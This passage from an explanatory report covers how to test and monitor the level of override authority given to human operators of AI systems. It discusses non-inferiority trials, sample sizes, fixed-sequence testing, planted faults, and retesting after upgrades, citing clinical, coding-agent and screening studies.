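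If operators rarely use their authority to override a system, every level of authority will perform alike and pass a non-inferiority test. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divided 149 hospital patients between two groups, one given insulin doses that software recommended and doctors confirmed, the other given doses that senior doctors set themselves. Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% without it. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 points, so its lower end was well within the six-point margin. But because the doctors accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, the trial supports the software's doses and shows almost nothing about what happens when doctors override them.

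A trial of override authority should report how often operators used it at each level. If they rarely used it, a finding that performance did not fall may not last, as with the pharmacy managers who began to use their new pricing authority only after two months.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose 95% of cases succeed and the new level of authority really makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of passing, with at most a 2.5% chance of passing a level whose true loss is as large as the margin, each group needs about

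*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / *δ*²

independent cases. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. With a margin of one percentage point (*δ* = 0.01), *n* is about 7,450. With two points it is about 1,860, because doubling the margin divides the number by four.

The number of cases needed depends as much on the true effect as on the margin. If the new level actually lowers success by half a point, a one-point margin leaves only half a point to spare, and each group needs roughly 30,000 cases. If it raises success to 96%, about 1,700 per group are enough. Levels near the peak of the curve therefore take far fewer cases to approve than levels near the limit.

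These figures assume that each case is independent, but cases handled by the same operator tend to resemble each other. If each operator handles *m* cases and the correlation between them is *ρ* (rho), the organisation must multiply the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 50 cases per operator and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so each group needs about 14,750 cases from 295 operators. At 95% success, a correlation of 0.02 means that operators' true success rates typically differ from the average by about three percentage points, which is quite plausible. Giving each operator more cases helps less and less, and even with unlimited cases per operator, each group would need about 150 operators.

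Few organisations have that many. Those that don't can accept a wider margin, or let the same operators work at several levels, which cancels out differences in skill but brings back the problem of habits. They can also compare two methods on the same cases. *CrownGen* (2025), a study of AI-assisted dental crown design, used a margin of 0.10 on a three-point quality scale and had readers score only 26 cases, each under both methods.

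A continuous measure may also need fewer cases than a success-or-failure measure. Ying and colleagues planned for 142 patients, assuming that time in the target range would have a standard deviation of 12 points. It turned out to be nearly 17, which would have required about twice as many patients. The trial still passed because the software did slightly better than the doctors. A small pilot to measure the spread would have been a safer basis for choosing the sample size.

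### Testing from least to most authority

If an organisation tests many levels and keeps the highest one that passes, each extra level tested raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If ten levels were all exactly at the performance floor and their results were independent, that chance would be about 22%.

Testing in a fixed order removes this problem. *Learn then Test* (2021), a paper on controlling the errors of prediction software, describes this method, which statisticians call fixed-sequence testing. The organisation starts with the lowest level of authority and tests each level at the full 2.5% standard. It moves to the next level only after a pass and stops testing permanently at the first failure.

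Testing the levels in a fixed order requires no correction for the number of tests. Suppose the fourth level is the first that is truly below the floor. The organisation can set the limit too high only if it wrongly passes the fourth level, which has at most a 2.5% chance of happening. It could wrongly pass a later level only after making that mistake, so testing more levels doesn't add to the risk. The organisation must fix the order before seeing any results.

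Suppose the customer-service company tries each level on 5,000 independent replies, with the program alone as its reference and a margin of two points.

| What clerks may override | Difference from the program alone | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | +4 points | +2.9 to +5.1 | Pass |
| Refunds and complaints | +1 point | −0.1 to +2.1 | Pass |
| Every reply | −2 points | −3.2 to −0.8 | Fail |

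The most control clerks can safely be given is the power to override replies about refunds and complaints. When they could override every reply, the measured result was 88%, which is exactly the minimum allowed. But each level was tested on only 5,000 replies, so the true loss might be more than the three points measured, which would put the result below the minimum.

The method tends to give operators too little authority. If three acceptable levels each have an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only about half the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about a 93% chance of passing, which takes roughly 11,000 cases per group in the example with 95% success and a one-point margin. The method also never reaches an acceptable level beyond an unacceptable one. *Learn then Test* allows several starting points if they split the permitted error, so two starting points might get 1.25%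 each.

If the reference is the best arrangement tested, the company should measure that arrangement again on new cases and use those results to set the floor. The highest score in a trial is usually partly due to luck, so a floor based on it would be too high.

Testing the levels of authority one after another also protects customers, because no one gets wide authority until narrower authority has passed its test. Each stage needs its own comparison group, because customers' questions may have changed since the previous stage.

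### Rare failures and planted faults

A test of ordinary cases is of little use for disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

which is the 95% upper bound when a trial has no failures. The 7,450 cases that could settle a one-point margin would show only that disasters probably happen less than once in 2,500 cases. To get that down to one in 100,000, the organisation would need 300,000 cases without a single disaster.

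The alternative is to create the fault and see what operators do. The rate of harm is then

how often the fault occurs × the share of faults that operators mishandle.

Suppose engineers know that a sensor fails once in 10,000 flights, and crews mishandle 20 of 200 simulated failures. The estimated rate of harm is then one in 100,000 flights, and finding it took 200 simulations. The estimate depends on a complete list of faults, because it leaves out any that nobody thought of. The test should also include false alarms, when the automation is working properly, to measure how often operators cancel an action they should have left alone.

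In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work and had 36 people each use the agent for six short programming tasks. Two tasks had correct code, two had an error that automatic checks caught, and two had a hidden error that the checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the hidden error, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so asking operators whether they checked properly cannot replace a test.

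The results also suggest that people check more when they expect a fault. Right after a task with a visible error, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also did better in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out, though practice could explain that.

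Four of the six tasks contained an error. In a job where one output in a hundred is wrong, operators would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than they did here. But a programmer responsible for any bugs may check more carefully than a paid volunteer.

The most realistic test is to plant a few faults among ordinary cases at unpredictable times. A colleague or a second program must stop any planted error before it reaches a customer. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures can damage operators' trust, so it seems best to tell staff that such tests take place without saying when. Faults too dangerous to plant in real work should be tested in a simulator, with all the alarms that would accompany them. Boeing left those alarms out when it tested how pilots would respond to MCAS. An organisation can estimate how much expecting a test changes operators' performance by planting the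 same kind of harmless fault in announced and unannounced tests.

### Monitoring and retesting

After the trial, the easiest figure to collect is how often operators override the system, but it is a poor guide to performance. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models shared a maze with a person and on each turn either moved themselves or asked the person to move. At first, three capable models asked the person about 80% of the time when the person had the shorter route, and otherwise almost always moved themselves. A weak model asked the person for 60–65% of moves wherever the two stood. The four human players also wrote the paper, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, a high rate of human involvement can come from good judgement about when a person is useful or from a machine that can't cope. Likewise, a falling override rate can mean better outputs or less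 careful operators.

Three other measures are more informative:

- **Override precision**, from a check of the cases operators changed. A fall means more overrides are doing harm, perhaps because the system has improved.
- **Missed errors**, from a check of a random sample of the cases operators left alone. If 6 of 200 are wrong, the true share is probably between about 1% and 6%, so small samples reveal only large changes.
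- **Near misses**, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist stops before it reaches the patient. These are more common than accidents and so give earlier warning, but reports can also rise because staff have become more willing to make them.

The organisation should decide beforehand what result will count as an alarm. If it tests for a fall every week at the 2.5% standard, it can expect at least one false alarm a year even when nothing has changed.

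None of these measures shows how the system would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose replaying a random sample of finished tasks with only the person or only the AI. The organisation predicts how the AI alone would have done on each task, then uses the replays to correct the predictions. If it replays one task in five, each correction counts five times so that it also represents the four tasks not replayed. The organisation replays tasks more often where predictions are unreliable, where a replay takes few resources and where the comparison is harder to settle. This method can do worse than a simpler rule when the comparisons with the person and with the AI are about equally hard.

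Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed six clinical settings. In all of them, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Replays suit work that someone can score afterwards, such as computer code or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, but they can't show whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

A new version of the system is the clearest reason to test again. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that a better AI does not necessarily improve the decisions of the people it assists. An upgrade can also change the operators' role even if the rules stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version that MASAI used with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one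 to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, a second radiologist reads the mammograms with the top score, so the upgrade would change which women get a second reading.

The organisation should also retest when many operators are new, when their training changes, or when different kinds of case start to arrive. It doesn't always have to repeat the whole trial. A set of planted faults and a few hundred replays can show whether there has been a large change, and if so, a full test can follow. Meanwhile, operators can return to the highest level of override that good evidence still supports, as long as they keep any power they need to stop immediate harm.
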